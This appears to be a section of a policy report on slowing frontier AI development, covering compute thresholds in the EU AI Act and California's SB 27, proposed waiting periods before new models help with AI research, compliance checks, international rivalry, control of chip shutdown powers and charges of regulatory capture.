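The EU's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company that does all this may train a model as large as it likes, so the threshold hinders the development of general intelligence only by adding some cost. Aguirre criticises the Act for not treating AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk, and for exempting military AI.

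Many people who build these systems want governments to be able to do more. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government for tools that could slow AI if necessary. The letter would not itself slow AI, and it did not say when the tools should be used.

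Anthropic's chief executive went further at the end of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might get ahead. But he thinks companies must slow down enough to manage the risks, and he outlines a law covering risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower overall pace for the strongest models. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that a new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

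Such a wait slows a company more when the new model is more useful for research. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a company that keeps working with the old model during a wait of *W* days finishes what the new one could have done in *W*/*s* days. The wait therefore delays its research by *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
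|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 81 days |

The rule slows progress only a little while each model adds little to research, and slows it more as models take over the work. It would therefore slow a runaway, in which each system quickly builds a better one, more than it slows progress today. The calculation assumes that faster research leads directly to faster progress, but experiments also take computing time.

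*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version by itself. The company has also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve their alignment and protect their weights. A company can evidently show some restraint without waiting for its rivals, though six weeks is far shorter than the multi-year delays that are sometimes optimal in Bostrom's model.

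On 8 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would make a waiting period a legal requirement. SB 27 would apply from April 2027 to developers that have trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Such a developer could not use a new model to speed up its research until a set time after the model's weights last changed. It could also devote only a set share of its computing power to research. The bill leaves the length of the wait and the size of the share blank for now.

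Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026) support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. They expect the cap on research to have an immediate effect and the waiting period to matter most once research is automated. They hope for a delay of about a year but call that quite optimistic. Four of them publish forecasts in which AI matches the best human researchers during 2027, so they fear the bill may come too late.

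Their main criticism is that models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP are exempt from the wait. Because algorithms improve quickly, a new model just under the threshold may be better than the older, larger models that the rule would allow, and a company could use it for research instead. The fixed threshold would start to become less effective almost as soon as the law came into force.

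Several of these rules use the same number for very different purposes:

| Proposal or law | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Duties to test, reduce risks and report incidents |
| SB 27 | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | A wait before the model can help with research |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Reporting |
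| Aguirre's proposal | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Prohibition |

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders suggested limiting intelligence directly. According to VandeHei and Allen, they want the leading developers to adopt shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Such a limit would not weaken as algorithms improved. But unlike a limit on computing power, it would require an agreed way to measure intelligence.

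### Checking who complies

Computing power is easier to check than most things about AI, since a large cluster is expensive, uses a lot of electricity and depends on chips from a few suppliers. It is harder to find out what a company uses that power for. SB 27 limits only the share used for research, and the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments. Lifland and colleagues point out that each developer could choose its own way of measuring, and would pick the one that gave the lowest share. Independent checks of the companies' reports would begin in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not do its own audits before then.

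A cap on total computing power, like Aguirre's, avoids the argument about what counts as research, but enforcing it still requires knowing who has the chips. Companies have already bought many chips that no regulator tracks, and some would probably go missing. Anyone evading the cap would need tens of thousands of chips to build a leading model. That many are hard to hide now, but hiding enough will get easier as the number needed falls.

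### Rivals who carry on

If only some developers obey a limit, the others may overtake them. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. These aims conflict somewhat, because China has less reason to accept a limit from a country that is trying to keep it behind. Aguirre thinks both countries have to decide for themselves that they do not want superintelligence, since the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from building what they strongly want. An agreement would then mainly reassure each country that the other was not cheating. Countries that refused to join would lose access to the best chips, though this threat would be weaker against a country that could make its own.

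It is uncertain whether the leading governments will reach that view, but an imperfect limit may still be worthwhile. Amodei's proposed wait would apply to all American companies, so it would leave them in roughly the same order, and they could lose at most three months per model to a foreign rival. A permanent American ban with no foreign counterpart would give foreign developers the lead and might not reduce the danger at all.

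A rule that delays only the leading commercial models could narrow their lead over the best downloadable models, which are some months behind. If the gap is six months and the rule delays the leaders by three, the gap could shrink to three months, leaving hospitals and banks less time to prepare. It might shrink by less, since the makers of downloadable models often learn from the leaders, so a slower leader may slow them too. It would help to apply the rule to every developer that trains with more than a given amount of computing power, as Aguirre would, with no exemption for downloadable models. Even then, the rule could not recall models that people have already downloaded.

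### Who holds the switch

A regulator that can shut down chips remotely could use that power against a company that had offended the government, or let the army exceed the limit while stopping everyone else. Aguirre concedes that his scheme resembles nationalising a country's computing power, although he prefers it to having governments take over the strongest AI systems. He would let the regulator see how much computation was taking place but not the data or the models. He also describes dividing control so that a chip carries out an instruction only if several authorities sign it. If three out of five countries had to sign, for instance, no single country could switch off another's data centres.

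A published limit that applies to everyone leaves officials little room for favouritism but goes out of date, whereas an agency with wide discretion can keep up with the technology but can also abuse its position. SB 27 includes both a fixed limit and official discretion, since California's emergency services office could limit the pace of AI in other ways from July 2027. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose could supervise the destruction of a forbidden system. Courts and legislatures would need to watch such an agency closely. Power would still be concentrated without limits, because a few companies already decide how capable the strongest systems become, and the public cannot vote them out.

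Sacks suspects that those companies would benefit most. VandeHei and Allen quote him as calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He says the plan would create fixed costs that large companies with a single family of models could absorb, but businesses with many small custom models could not. Simple arithmetic supports his point where the rules require paperwork. If an assessment and an audit cost $5 million, they add 0.5% to a research budget of $1 billion and 50% to a budget of $10 million.

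The charge applies to some parts of the plan much more than to others. Evaluators and audits cost every developer about the same amount, but a waiting period hurts the company with the best model most, and a ceiling on computing power lets newcomers catch up with the leaders. Amodei's own company would bear a large share of this burden. He may still be wrong about the details, and a company that helps write the rules will tend to prefer ones it can accept, so legislators should not simply adopt its draft.

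Exempting small developers would answer Sacks's complaint, and SB 27 applies only to developers that spend over $1 billion a year. But Lifland and colleagues note that a startup could then use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the results could reach the large developer. A lower spending threshold would prevent some of this, but it would also cover more of the small companies that Sacks wants to protect.
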